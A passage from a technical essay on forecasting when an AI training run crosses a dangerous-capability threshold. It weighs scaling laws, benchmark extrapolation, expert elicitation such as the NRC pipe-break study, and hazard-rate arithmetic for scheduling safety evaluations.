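Some abilities may appear only in large models, in which case no practical amount of help would reveal them in a small one. Hu and colleagues found possible cases among eight tasks that required models to follow unusual patterns in a prompt. On three tasks, one or two of the smallest models never succeeded, even with 100,000 attempts per question. As models grew, performance on the other five improved faster than the formula allows. Each task had only 20 questions, so this evidence is limited.

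They suggested that a model may contain several circuits, or internal mechanisms, that can solve the same problem. A weak circuit that works in small models could hide one that improves faster with scale, just as the heat-driven failures hid the corrosion. Suppose one circuit solves a problem 1% of the time and its −ln p falls by 10% with each doubling. A second circuit succeeds only once in 500 million attempts, but its −ln p halves with each doubling. After four doublings, the second circuit would succeed about 29% of the time, but a developer who had tested only the small model would predict the first circuit's 5%.

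Hints can fail in small models too. Delphi models below 10^22 operations scored at most 12% on GSM8K even when van Adrichem and colleagues showed them the whole solution up to the final answer. Logit mixing avoided this problem by relying more on the teacher, but nobody has a teacher for a capability beyond the frontier. Using a weaker model as the teacher, with a solution in its prompt, worked badly for the released families, partly because its answers referred to the hint.

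The problem may not be universal. Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning shifted the starting point by a consistent amount across model sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes work that used simpler tasks as predictors and found emergent abilities harder to forecast than others, but not entirely unpredictable. Yu and colleagues cite research in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at finding solutions that their base versions could already produce occasionally. If that holds generally, a base model should show traces of the abilities that post-training will strengthen.

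These replies are most convincing for familiar abilities, where researchers have training examples, worked solutions or a model that already succeeds. They are weaker for a new training method. Yu and colleagues compared only post-training recipes that already existed, and Snell and colleagues warned that their law might not apply to models trained differently. Snell and colleagues also don't know whether fine-tuning speeds up a change inside the model or only reveals an ability it already has.

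A developer can try a new training method on a small model before using it on a large one. If the small model gains the dangerous capability, that is a strong warning, but a larger model trained the same way may still gain it even if the small one doesn't. Instruction fine-tuning, for example, at first seemed to help only very large models.

A negative result on a small model should therefore lower the estimated hazard only modestly. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance of a crossing in the next two doublings, and a 40% chance that a crossing, if it happened, would come by a route that the stress doesn't speed up. If the stressed model doesn't show the capability, the chance of a crossing falls to 9%, the same as after one clean result from an evaluation that misses the capability 40% of the time. The hazard falls from 0.11 to 0.05 per doubling, and under the square-root rule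 the developer would run about a third fewer evaluations.

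## Can scaling laws say when the threshold will be crossed?

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to smaller training runs, that predicts the result of a larger one. The developer measures what the small models can do without the extra help given in the previous section's stress tests, then extends the fitted curve to the larger run.

Using scaling laws to forecast when a model will cross the threshold takes four steps. The developer predicts the model's loss (its average prediction error on text) from its training compute, then predicts a benchmark score from the loss. The developer must then judge what that score implies about real-world ability, and compare that ability with the threshold. Researchers understand the step from compute to loss well, but know much less about the others.

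### From compute to loss

The usual formula, which Lourie and colleagues use in their work on small models, depends on the number of parameters p and the number of training tokens d:

L(p, d) = E + A / p^α + B / d^β

E is the error that no amount of training removes. The other two terms shrink as the developer adds parameters or data. Compute is roughly proportional to p × d, so each compute budget has a best split between parameters and data. At that split, the reducible part of the loss is proportional to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is compute. If α and β are both 0.3, the combined exponent is 0.15, and the example run's 16-fold increase in compute removes about a third of the reducible loss.

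Even at this step, two influential studies, from 2020 and 2022, reached different conclusions about whether parameters should grow faster than data. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method. In Lourie and colleagues' experiments, the way parameters were counted made little difference to the forecast, but lowering the learning rate during each run cut its squared error by 98%.

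Published tests of the formula also extrapolate less far than a frontier developer would need. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a benchmark for "far extrapolation" in which researchers fit a curve to 400 runs and predict seven larger ones. The larger runs used 1.7 to 5.4 times as much compute, or 0.8 to 2.4 doublings, while the example run covers four doublings.

### From loss to a benchmark score

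If the training data stay the same, a developer can use loss to compare two existing models, but not to predict what a model with a lower loss than any before it will be able to do.

In the best case, the score y follows a simple function of the loss x, such as y = a exp(cx) + b. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) and found this kind of smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, were very noisy or rose suddenly. The 2024 study had claimed only that the average over many tasks was predictable. It left individual tasks to future work, and a dangerous capability is more like an individual task than an average.

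Scores on the same task can also follow different trends in different experiments. Scores on CommonsenseQA changed direction in one set of models but followed a clean curve in another, where the researchers used more answer choices and a different model design.

Average errors can still be small. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that S-shaped curves predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with a mean error of 3.56 percentage points. A neural network that learned from earlier checkpoints' scores and token-by-token errors reduced this to 1.99. But the average can be low even when errors on a few tasks are large, and the tasks that matter here are those on which scores rise suddenly.

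In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced part of the difficulty to how multiple-choice tests are scored. For each question in ARC Challenge, a science exam, they measured how closely models' scores tracked training compute. When the score was the log probability of the right answer, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. That figure fell to 40% when the score was the right answer's share of the probability given to all the listed answers. Marking each answer simply right or wrong lowered the figure further.

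Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because this requires forecasting the probability the model gives to every wrong answer as well as the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-choice question a probability of 40%. It gets the point if the other three answers have 20% each, but loses it if one of them has the whole 60%. Using a smoother measure, the squared error of the probabilities, did little to improve the forecasts, which limits the earlier argument that smooth measures make sudden abilities predictable.

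Open-ended tasks have no listed wrong answers. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, tested the Pythia models on 128 school maths problems from GSM8K and 128 competition problems. Their simplest law for the pass rate, the share of problems a model solves within a given number of attempts, was

−ln(pass rate) = E + A / C^α

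They predicted the results of the model trained with the most compute from those of models trained with less. On GSM8K, with one attempt per problem, the forecast became reliable once the largest model in the fit was within about two orders of magnitude (6.6 doublings) of the target's compute. The remaining error was about 10% of −ln(pass rate). If a model's true pass rate is 5%, an error of that size gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%, depending on its direction.

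This extrapolation covers a longer range than the example run, but it applies only to one family of models trained on the same data with the same recipe. The fitted E for a single attempt was about 2, which implies that no amount of compute would raise the pass rate above exp(−2), or 13.5%. The Delphi model that van Adrichem and colleagues tested scored 25.9% on GSM8K with less than five times the compute of the largest Pythia model. The comparison isn't exact because Delphi used a different recipe, but it suggests that a curve that accurately predicts the next model's pass rate within a family can still be badly wrong about the highest rate models can reach.

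### From a score to the threshold

No comparable formula links benchmark scores to real-world ability. Fitting one would require many models that have both a benchmark score and a measured real-world effect, such as how much they help novices attempting a laboratory task. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template that companies can adapt, calls simple benchmarks "only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities". It reports that OpenAI's o1 scored 33% on BioLP-Bench, a test about laboratory protocols, and that the average expert scored 38.4%. OpenAI nonetheless judged a later model, o3, to be below its High threshold in biology.

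The template suggests that developers publish two scores for each threshold. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the first lacks the capability. The second is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The wider the gap between them, the less the developer knows about this step. If the two scores were 40% and 70%, and models gained seven points per doubling, closing the gap would take 4.3 doublings, which is longer than the example run.

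The threshold's wording adds more uncertainty, since a change of a few points can move the crossing by several doublings. If the errors in the four steps are independent, their variances add. Suppose the standard deviations, in doublings, are 0.3 for predicting loss, 1 for predicting the score, 2 for judging real-world ability and 1 for interpreting the threshold. The total standard deviation is then about 2.5 doublings, and predicting the loss perfectly would reduce it by only about 0.02.

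### Turning a forecast into a hazard

Suppose the developer describes the crossing point with a normal distribution that has mean m and standard deviation s. If the model has not crossed by a, the chance that it crosses by b is

[Φ((b − m)/s) − Φ((a − m)/s)] / [1 − Φ((a − m)/s)]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example run, a is 3 and b is 4. For the assessor who expects a crossing at five doublings with a standard deviation of 1.5, this gives (0.252 − 0.091) / 0.909, the same 18% as before. The table gives the chance of a crossing in the last doubling for other forecasts, assuming that the 12 clean evaluations were perfect.

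| Predicted crossing | Standard deviation 0.5 | Standard deviation 1.5 | Standard deviation 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 49% | 33% | 21% |
| 5 doublings | 2% | 18% | 16% |
| 6 doublings | Under 0.01% | 7% | 11% |
| 8 doublings | Under 0.01% | 0.3% | 5% |

The forecast's error bar matters as much as its central estimate. If the crossing is predicted at five doublings, increasing the standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.5 doublings makes a crossing in the last doubling of the run about eight times as likely. Under the costs assumed earlier, the developer would then run 4.4 checks in that doubling instead of 1.5. Increasing the standard deviation again, to 3, makes a crossing there slightly less likely, because more of the probability lies far beyond the end of the run or in the first three doublings, which the clean record has ruled out.

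Overconfidence is most harmful when a forecast is reassuring. If the threshold is predicted to be crossed at eight doublings, the chance of crossing it in the last doubling is 0.3% with a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings and 5% with a standard deviation of 3.

The developer can estimate the standard deviation by dividing the errors in past score forecasts by the number of points gained per doubling of compute. When van Adrichem and colleagues fitted an ordinary scaling law to Delphi models trained with up to 10^22 operations, its forecast for the model trained with 10^23 was 12 points too low. At about seven points per doubling, that is an error of 1.7 doublings in a forecast only 3.3 doublings ahead. A standard deviation of 0.5 doublings would therefore be hard to defend, even for a crossing defined by a benchmark score alone.

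### Curves drawn from many developers' models

A single developer has few large models from which to estimate a scaling law. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 public models instead. Model families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so the researchers first summarised each model's standard benchmark results in a few combined scores. One score, roughly a measure of general ability, explained nearly 80% of the variation among 77 base models, and three scores together explained about 97%. Within each family, the general score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to predict performance on a harder task from the combined scores.

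Ruan and colleagues fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and tested them on 30 stronger ones. On four tasks that other researchers had called emergent, the curves predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training compute did. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These forecasts were also accurate, and are more convincing because nobody could have adjusted the formulas to fit the new results.

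There is less evidence for agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. The curves accurately predicted how GPT-4 and Claude 2 would perform on one collection of agent tasks and how GPT-4 would perform on another, but no other models were held out to test the predictions. The method also needs a model's benchmark scores, so it can estimate how an existing checkpoint would do on an expensive test, but predicting how a future checkpoint would do requires a separate forecast of its general ability.

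In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether such curves stay accurate as the field changes. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a line that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute should fall below after post-training. On four benchmarks, the line for one period also held for the next, and the share of models below it was off by less than two percentage points. On difficult maths problems, the line kept rising because newer models did better with the same compute.

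An error of two points is large here because only 2% of models should lie above the line, so the true share could be twice that. Those are also the models most likely to cross a threshold first. Zhang and colleagues tested each line only within the range of compute that earlier models had covered, so their results measure how well a curve keeps its accuracy over time but not how well it predicts larger models.

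### The forecasts for 2026

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes dated predictions for three agent benchmarks. It first compares six methods on 38 older models. One method used a model's release date to predict a general score, then used that score to predict the benchmark score. Its typical error was 8.2 points, compared with 9.5 when users' ratings of models replaced the general score. Starting from training compute instead of release date raised these errors to 10.5 and 19.7 points, respectively.

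They based the real forecasts on release date and user ratings because developers no longer published the training compute for most frontier models. For January 2026, they predicted scores of 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and 66% on the hacking exercises in Cybench, both with strong elicitation. With a simple scaffold, the forecasts were 54% and 55%. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, they predicted a score of 0.73, where 1 is the expert baseline.

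They also forecast when scores would reach a high level, which is closer to forecasting when the threshold will be crossed. The last column of the table assumes that each 95% interval comes from a normal distribution and, as before, that effective compute doubles four to eight times a year.

| Target | Central date | 95% interval | Approximate standard deviation in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, strong elicitation | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 2 to 4 |
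| 90% on Cybench, strong elicitation | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 3 to 6 |
| Expert baseline on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 8 to 16 |

The conversion is crude because the distributions have long tails towards later dates. But even the most precise of these forecasts is less certain than the middle column of the earlier hazard table, and it concerns a benchmark score rather than a real-world threshold.

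Cybench allows a partial check of the forecast. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 100% in February 2026, two months before the start of the forecast interval for reaching 90%. But the model had 30 attempts at each exercise, so its score doesn't prove that the forecast was wrong under the conditions it assumed. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that they didn't account for much heavier use of computing power at test time. That omission is serious for a safety threshold because an attacker can also make 30 attempts.

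### What breaks the compute axis

Extra attempts are one form of inference-time compute, the computing power a model uses when answering. In the 2025 maths study, Schaeffer and colleagues found that extra attempts also made error fall faster as training compute grew, so adding a fixed amount to every model's score would not correct for them. On GSM8K, the exponent α rose from 0.121 with one attempt to 0.375 with 10,000, which means that each doubling of training compute removed 8% of the reducible error with one attempt and 23% with 10,000. A developer who forecasts from single attempts could therefore underestimate how quickly a persistent attacker's success rate will grow.

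Better scaffolds have a similar effect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Pimpale and colleagues' simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public one, with no change in training compute.

Most of this work counts only pretraining compute and leaves out reinforcement learning. The omission matters more for some skills than for others. Zhang and colleagues found that base models were close to the best post-trained models on a test of knowledge, but far below them on difficult maths and on following instructions. A curve fitted to base models would therefore miss much of the improvement in reasoning. A developer could fit a second curve to reinforcement-learning compute, but would have to collect new data whenever the method changed.

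Changing the training data can make losses hard to compare. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at models trained on two collections of web text. For the same loss, the first collection seemed to give better results on a question-answering task when they measured loss on one set of text, but the second seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

Performance also depends on how the developer divides compute between parameters and data. Developers often train a smaller model on more data than the formula's optimum, because a smaller model costs less to run. Schaeffer and colleagues derived the resulting penalty. If α and β are both 0.3, a model with a quarter of the optimal number of parameters and four times the optimal amount of data performs like an optimal model trained with 57% of the compute, which puts it 0.8 doublings of compute behind. If the developer later returns to the optimal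 split, ability will rise faster than the increase in compute alone would predict.

Faster algorithmic progress, such as Anthropic's recent acceleration, has the same effect. If a new training method is twice as efficient as the developer assumed, a crossing predicted at five doublings comes at four by the developer's count. With a standard deviation of 1.5 doublings, the chance of a crossing in the last doubling rises from 18% to 33%.

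### Forecasting from below the threshold

The best argument for using scaling laws anyway is that broad trends have been smooth and a developer can easily update its forecast as the run proceeds. Suppose a score rises linearly by seven points per doubling and is on course to reach the threshold at five doublings. Each checkpoint's score has a sampling error of two points, about what a 600-question test gives when the score is near 50%. The standard deviation of the predicted crossing is 2.2 doublings after four checkpoints, 0.7 after eight, and 0.3 after 12. By then the developer would have good reason to expect that the score won't cross the threshold in the last doubling.

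Extrapolating a scaling law to the threshold depends on the trend staying straight and on scores having already risen above their minimum. For a severe capability, scores may stay near zero until shortly before the crossing, so the developer has the least data about the part of the curve that matters most. Van Adrichem and colleagues chose forecasting problems in which some models scored zero. Ordinary scaling laws had a median error of 21 points on these problems, compared with 4.3 when they added hints. The errors also varied in direction. On the Delphi models, an ordinary law fitted to the three smallest overestimated the larger models' scores, while one fitted to models with up to 10^20 operations underestimated them.

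Low scores also can't show where a curve will level off. Consider two S-shaped curves, one that rises to 100% and passes 50% at six doublings, and another that never rises above 40%. If x is the number of doublings, they could be

1 / (1 + exp(6 − x)) and 0.4 / (1 + exp(5.08 − x))

After three doublings, the first model gives a score of 4.7% and the second 4.4%. The developer would need a test with more than 15,000 questions to distinguish them reliably at that checkpoint. If the capability threshold is 50%, only one of the models will ever cross it.

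Developers behind the frontier are in a better position to forecast this, because they can see the next part of the curve in results from other companies' larger models. METR wrote its template mainly for these developers. Under it, they would use scaling laws to forecast how much compute they would need to exceed a set of benchmark scores, and would share those forecasts with an outside auditor every three to six months.

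Under the template, a developer whose leading model is near a dangerous threshold must also write a safety case before training it further. The case must establish that the next increase in scale won't pass a threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve it. Suppose the developer of the example run can defend any predicted crossing between four and six doublings, with any standard deviation between 1.5 and 3. The chance of a crossing in the last doubling is then between 7% and 33%. The forecast is good enough to plan evaluations, because checking every quarter-doubling would cost at most 11% more than the best schedule anywhere in that range. But it couldn't support a safety case that required the chance of a crossing in the last doubling to be below 5%.

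## Can experts and forecasters supply the rate?

People can judge how likely a capability is to emerge even when no model has shown it and there are no rising scores to extrapolate. Engineers have formal methods for turning such judgements into probabilities, but forecasters' record on AI capabilities is short and mixed.

### Asking for a distribution

In structured expert elicitation, an analyst asks each expert for quantiles, because a single best guess such as "six doublings" doesn't give the hazard, which is the chance of a crossing in the next doubling if none has happened yet. An expert might give a 5% chance that the example run's model crosses the threshold before three doublings, 50% before six and 95% before twelve. If we spread the 45% between the first two answers evenly, 15% falls in the run's last doubling. After three doublings without a crossing, the chance of one in that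 last doubling is 0.15/0.95, or 16%.

Experts tend to make their ranges too narrow. To measure this, analysts add seed questions, whose answers they know and the experts don't. Roger Cooke's classical model turns the results into weights. If an expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for 20 seed questions, about one true answer should fall below the lowest quantile, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest. Let p be these expected shares and s the shares observed over N questions. The mismatch is

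2N Σ s ln(s/p)

and the calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. The expert's weight is this score multiplied by a second one that rewards narrow ranges, and it drops to zero if calibration is below a cut-off.

Suppose an expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for 20 questions with known answers. If 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers fall in the four intervals these percentiles create, the expert's calibration score is 0.62. An expert with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores 0.006. If both give equally narrow ranges, the first expert gets about 100 times the weight of the second.

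The alternative is to weight all experts equally, which avoids relying on a handful of seed questions. With 12 seed questions, an expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 60% of the time has a 23% chance of missing three or fewer, which would look acceptable. Seed questions also need to resemble the real one, because skill at predicting next quarter's benchmark scores may not carry over to a capability that nobody has seen.

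### The nuclear regulator's pipe-break study

The best-documented parallel is *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* (NUREG-1829, 2008), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC wanted to know how often pipes and similar parts would break and drain a reactor's cooling water. A few small breaks had happened, but no large ones.

The staff tried out the questions on colleagues, then recruited 12 specialists. At the first meeting, the panel practised giving numerical judgements and divided the problem by pipe system, material and type of ageing. A few panelists calculated break frequencies for well-defined base cases. Each panelist then chose the base cases that seemed relevant and estimated how many times more or less likely other breaks were than those. For every ratio they gave a middle value and two bounds, with a 5% chance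 of the truth lying beyond each. Interviewers spent a day with each panelist, and the panelists could revise their answers afterwards and again after seeing the group's results.

The panelists largely agreed about what makes pipes break, but their frequency estimates differed widely. The 95% confidence intervals around the group's estimates spanned up to three orders of magnitude. To correct for overconfidence, the analysts widened any range that was narrower than the panel's typical one. This adjustment at most roughly doubled the mean frequencies.

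The pooling method mattered far more. The main estimates use the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the panelists' figures. The table compares its results for boiling-water reactors with those of the arithmetic mean, after the correction for overconfidence.

| Break at least this wide (inches) | Geometric mean, breaks per million reactor-years | Arithmetic mean | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
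| 1/2 | 650 | 1,400 | 2 |
| 1 7/8 | 130 | 410 | 3 |
| 3 1/4 | 29 | 340 | 12 |
| 7 | 7.3 | 260 | 36 |
| 18 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 41 | 0.0063 | 0.056 | 9 |

Most of the gap at seven inches came from one panelist, who expected corrosion cracks in certain large pipes to lead directly to a large break and gave a frequency about 100 times higher than the others did. Before the correction, switching to the arithmetic mean raised the estimates across both reactor types by a factor of 1.5 to 42. The NRC declined to recommend one set of figures for every use.

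The panel's estimates for the smallest breaks can be checked against the operating record. For boiling-water reactors, the panel estimated 650 breaks per million reactor-years and the record gave 550. For pressurised-water reactors, the figures were 7,300 and 3,600. The estimates agree well with the record, but many panelists had started from it, so the agreement is little evidence of their accuracy on the large breaks.

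### Pooling and the clean record

Under the square-root rule, a hazard estimate that is wrong by a factor of 42 makes the combined cost of testing and delay 3.3 times the minimum, so a developer has to choose carefully how to pool the experts' estimates. If it thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected hazard is the arithmetic mean of their estimates. The geometric mean makes sense if lone high estimates are usually mistakes.

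If four experts put the example run's hazard at 0.01 per doubling and a fifth puts it at 1, the geometric mean of their estimates is 0.025 and the arithmetic mean is 0.21. With the costs assumed earlier, these means give 1.6 and 4.6 checks per doubling, respectively, at the start of the run.

A developer that keeps the five opinions separate, instead of averaging them once, can also use the run much like a seed question and reweight the experts as results come in. If the fifth expert were right, three clean doublings would have had only a 5% chance, so that expert's weight falls from 20% to 1.3%. The chance of a crossing in the last doubling is then 1.8%.

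This works only if the experts also say how they expect the hazard to be spread over training. Suppose the fifth expert expects the same total hazard over the four doublings but thinks it grows as the fourth power of exposure. The clean record is then much less surprising, that expert keeps 7% of the weight, and the chance of a crossing in the last doubling is 7%. The analyst should therefore ask for the distribution of the crossing point, as above, and not for an average rate.

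### The record on AI

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. This rose to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a written test of solving laboratory problems.

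Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. A forecaster who puts the median five years away and assumes a constant hazard gives about a 7% chance of it happening in the next six months, so one such surprise could be bad luck. But the institute thought it likely that models had also reached a second capability on its list, strong performance on long questions about biological threats.

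Forecasters made the opposite mistake about laboratory work. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had language models from mid-2025. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 people to predict how many would finish all three. (Superforecasters are people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments.)

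| Group | Forecast, internet only | Forecast, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The 5.2% is about four people out of 77, which is compatible with a true success rate of 1% to 13%. Even the superforecasters' median lies outside that range. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were small and the differences between them were noisy. The trial also can't show how much later models would help.

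Forecasters predicted that a model would reach a test score later than one did, and they overestimated how much models would help novices in the lab. For a threshold defined by real help to novices, these errors partly offset each other, but a developer can't count on that happening again.

Parry and colleagues also used something close to seed questions. They ranked all participants on 12 questions with known answers and looked at the top-scoring fifth, which contained ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. That group's median estimate of the yearly risk of a large human-caused outbreak was 0.18%, against 0.3% for the full sample. Selecting the top scorers lowered the median by less than a factor of two, while the middle half of estimates in the full sample ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

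In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2030. The median was 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. METR had estimated in November 2025 that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete 27-minute tasks 80% of the time, which is about four doublings short of eight hours. If that task length doubled every three to six months, as the length for 50% success had been doing, a model would reach eight hours between late 2026 and late 2027. All three groups were therefore predicting a slowdown. They may be right, but a developer that relied on the experts' median would expect the capability several years later than the trend implies.

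METR and the institute also ran a small pilot, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), with eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters. They asked how likely it was that, before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If the probability is spread evenly over the period, these are hazards of about 0.07 and 0.025 a year. If either hazard were right, a developer that scheduled for their geometric mean would do only about 3% worse than one that scheduled for the correct hazard.

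Individual forecasts differed far more than the medians, by several orders of magnitude on several questions. Evidence that AI could outdo human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects would bring the two groups closer together. When told to assume this, the experts gave 20.5% and the superforecasters 18%. Both groups expected any acceleration to come from post-training rather than from more hardware. METR's later finding that growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration is consistent with this, though METR estimated the new pace at 1.9 times the old one, well below three times.

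### Risk models built on estimates

Some researchers ask experts to estimate the parts of a risk instead of the whole. The first step in this work, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), linked scores on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking exercises, to the chance that an attacker succeeds in creating malware. It concluded that the models of the time helped attackers slightly and that a model able to solve the whole benchmark would help them meaningfully.

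*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extends this to nine kinds of cyberattack. Its models multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts estimate each factor's value if a given benchmark task were the hardest an AI could do. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two. They answer again after a discussion.

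One scenario, a ransomware attack on a smaller company, required 50 such estimates from each person. Nine of the 43 invited specialists took part, and they covered only that scenario. For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different security experts.

On the shared scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, their estimates were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%. These errors compound when the estimates are multiplied together. If three factors are each half the human figure, their product is an eighth of the human result. In some cases, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were more than ten times higher than the simulated experts'.

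The simulated experts also gave some results that look like artefacts. In two scenarios, they estimated a lower risk with AI than without it. Murray and colleagues attribute part of this to the shape of the estimates. The baseline ranges had long upper tails, which pull the mean above the best guess. The model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges, which lowers the mean even if the best guess stays the same. The humans also made odd errors, including one who gave a figure a third of the no-AI baseline, apparently having overlooked the baseline.

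The validation so far consists of the comparison on one scenario and one security specialist's check for implausible values. Neither compares the estimates with real attacks, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* instead prints its author's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles beside those of six subject experts and five superforecasters, so readers can see how far the result depends on one person. However, agreement among reviewers doesn't show that any of them is right.

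Models of this kind estimate how much harm would result if an AI had a given capability, but not when it will have it. A developer could use them to estimate the harm from delay in the square-root rule, about which companies have published so little, but would still need another source for the hazard rate.

### From a calendar date to a hazard for one run

Most forecasts give dates for the industry as a whole. Suppose a panel estimates a 10% chance that some company will announce a model at the capability threshold within one year, and a 50% chance within three. The cumulative hazard is −ln(0.9) = 0.105 after one year and −ln(0.5) = 0.693 after three, so the hazard averages 0.105 a year in the first year and 0.294 a year over the next two.

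To apply this to the example run, the developer must convert years to doublings. If effective compute at the frontier doubles six times a year and the developer's last model was at the frontier, the run's four doublings correspond to eight months of industry progress. The result still depends on how the forecast is interpreted.

| Reading of the forecast | Average hazard per doubling | Chance of a crossing during the run |
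|---|---|---|
| The leading company announces a crossing at once, and this developer leads | 0.018 | 7% |
| The same, but announcements come six months after the crossing | 0.025 | 10% |
| The same, but announcements come a year after the crossing | 0.049 | 18% |
| Announcements are immediate, and four companies are equally likely to be first | 0.004 | 2% |

A single forecast has produced hazard estimates that differ by a factor of 11, depending on the assumptions applied to it. Assuming a delay between crossing and announcement raises the estimate, because crossings during this run would then be announced in a later period, which the panel considered riskier. Dividing the hazard among four companies assumes that luck largely determines which one crosses first. If the capability instead appears at a certain level of effective compute, the leading company faces the whole hazard, and the others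 face it when they reach that level.

Forecasts also depend on the success rate specified in the question. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) counts a model as able to do a task if it succeeds more than 90% of the time, whereas METR's main measure uses 50%. Opus 4.5's time horizon at 50% success is 3.6 doublings longer than at 80%, a difference of roughly one to two years at the pace of recent models. Forecasters may also assume a public model with ordinary tools, while the developer's threshold assumes the strongest elicitation an attacker could carry out.

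Even careful survey designers make wording mistakes. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised its first report on its expert panel because of an error involving metaprediction, which means forecasting what others will judge instead of the event itself.

A developer can avoid most of the conversion by asking forecasters about its own training run. The question would name the last tested model, the number of doublings in effective compute since then, the elicitation effort and the score that counts as a crossing, and it would have to define a doubling. METR's pilot defined growth in effective compute as the extra compute needed to match the newer model with the older model's algorithms, given about three months to adapt them. Some participants still seemed to understand the terms differently.

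### How much weight a panel deserves

Experts can consider information that no curve includes. If a developer plans a new post-training method, its researchers may be the only people who can estimate the chance that the method will produce a dangerous capability. A panel can also combine different kinds of evidence, as the nuclear specialists did with operating records and fracture calculations. If a capability leaves no trace in small models, benchmark scores or past runs, the only alternative to expert judgment may be a noninformative or conservative prior that uses no knowledge of AI.

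A large panel of experts provides less information than its size suggests, because its members read the same papers and use the same models. If the errors of any two experts have a correlation ρ, averaging n experts' estimates is as informative as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, 46 experts are about as informative as two independent ones. Discussion can make this correlation harder to notice. When Parry and colleagues surveyed their forecasters again, the estimates of outbreak risk had moved closer together, but by then the participants had seen each other's forecasts as well as the trial's results.

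The best-informed experts often work for the developer, which benefits from a low rate because it means fewer tests and an earlier release. Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, for example, covered only its own staff. The nuclear panel also had industry members, from Westinghouse and the power company Exelon, but it included a Swedish regulator and independent consultants, and the NRC published each panelist's numbers. A developer could likewise include outside experts who have seen the training recipe and earlier test results, and publish each expert's numbers.

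Feedback is the hardest thing to supply. Weather forecasters learn every day whether it rained, but nobody can score a forecast of the most severe capabilities until one of them appears. Forecasts of ordinary benchmark results can be scored sooner. If a developer asked its panel for quantiles on four such results before each run, it would have 20 seed questions after five runs, enough to distinguish the two experts in the earlier example. Until then, the panel's hazard estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. That error may be tolerable for scheduling cheap evaluations, but it could reverse a decision about whether to continue the run.

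## Can signals inside the run give warning?

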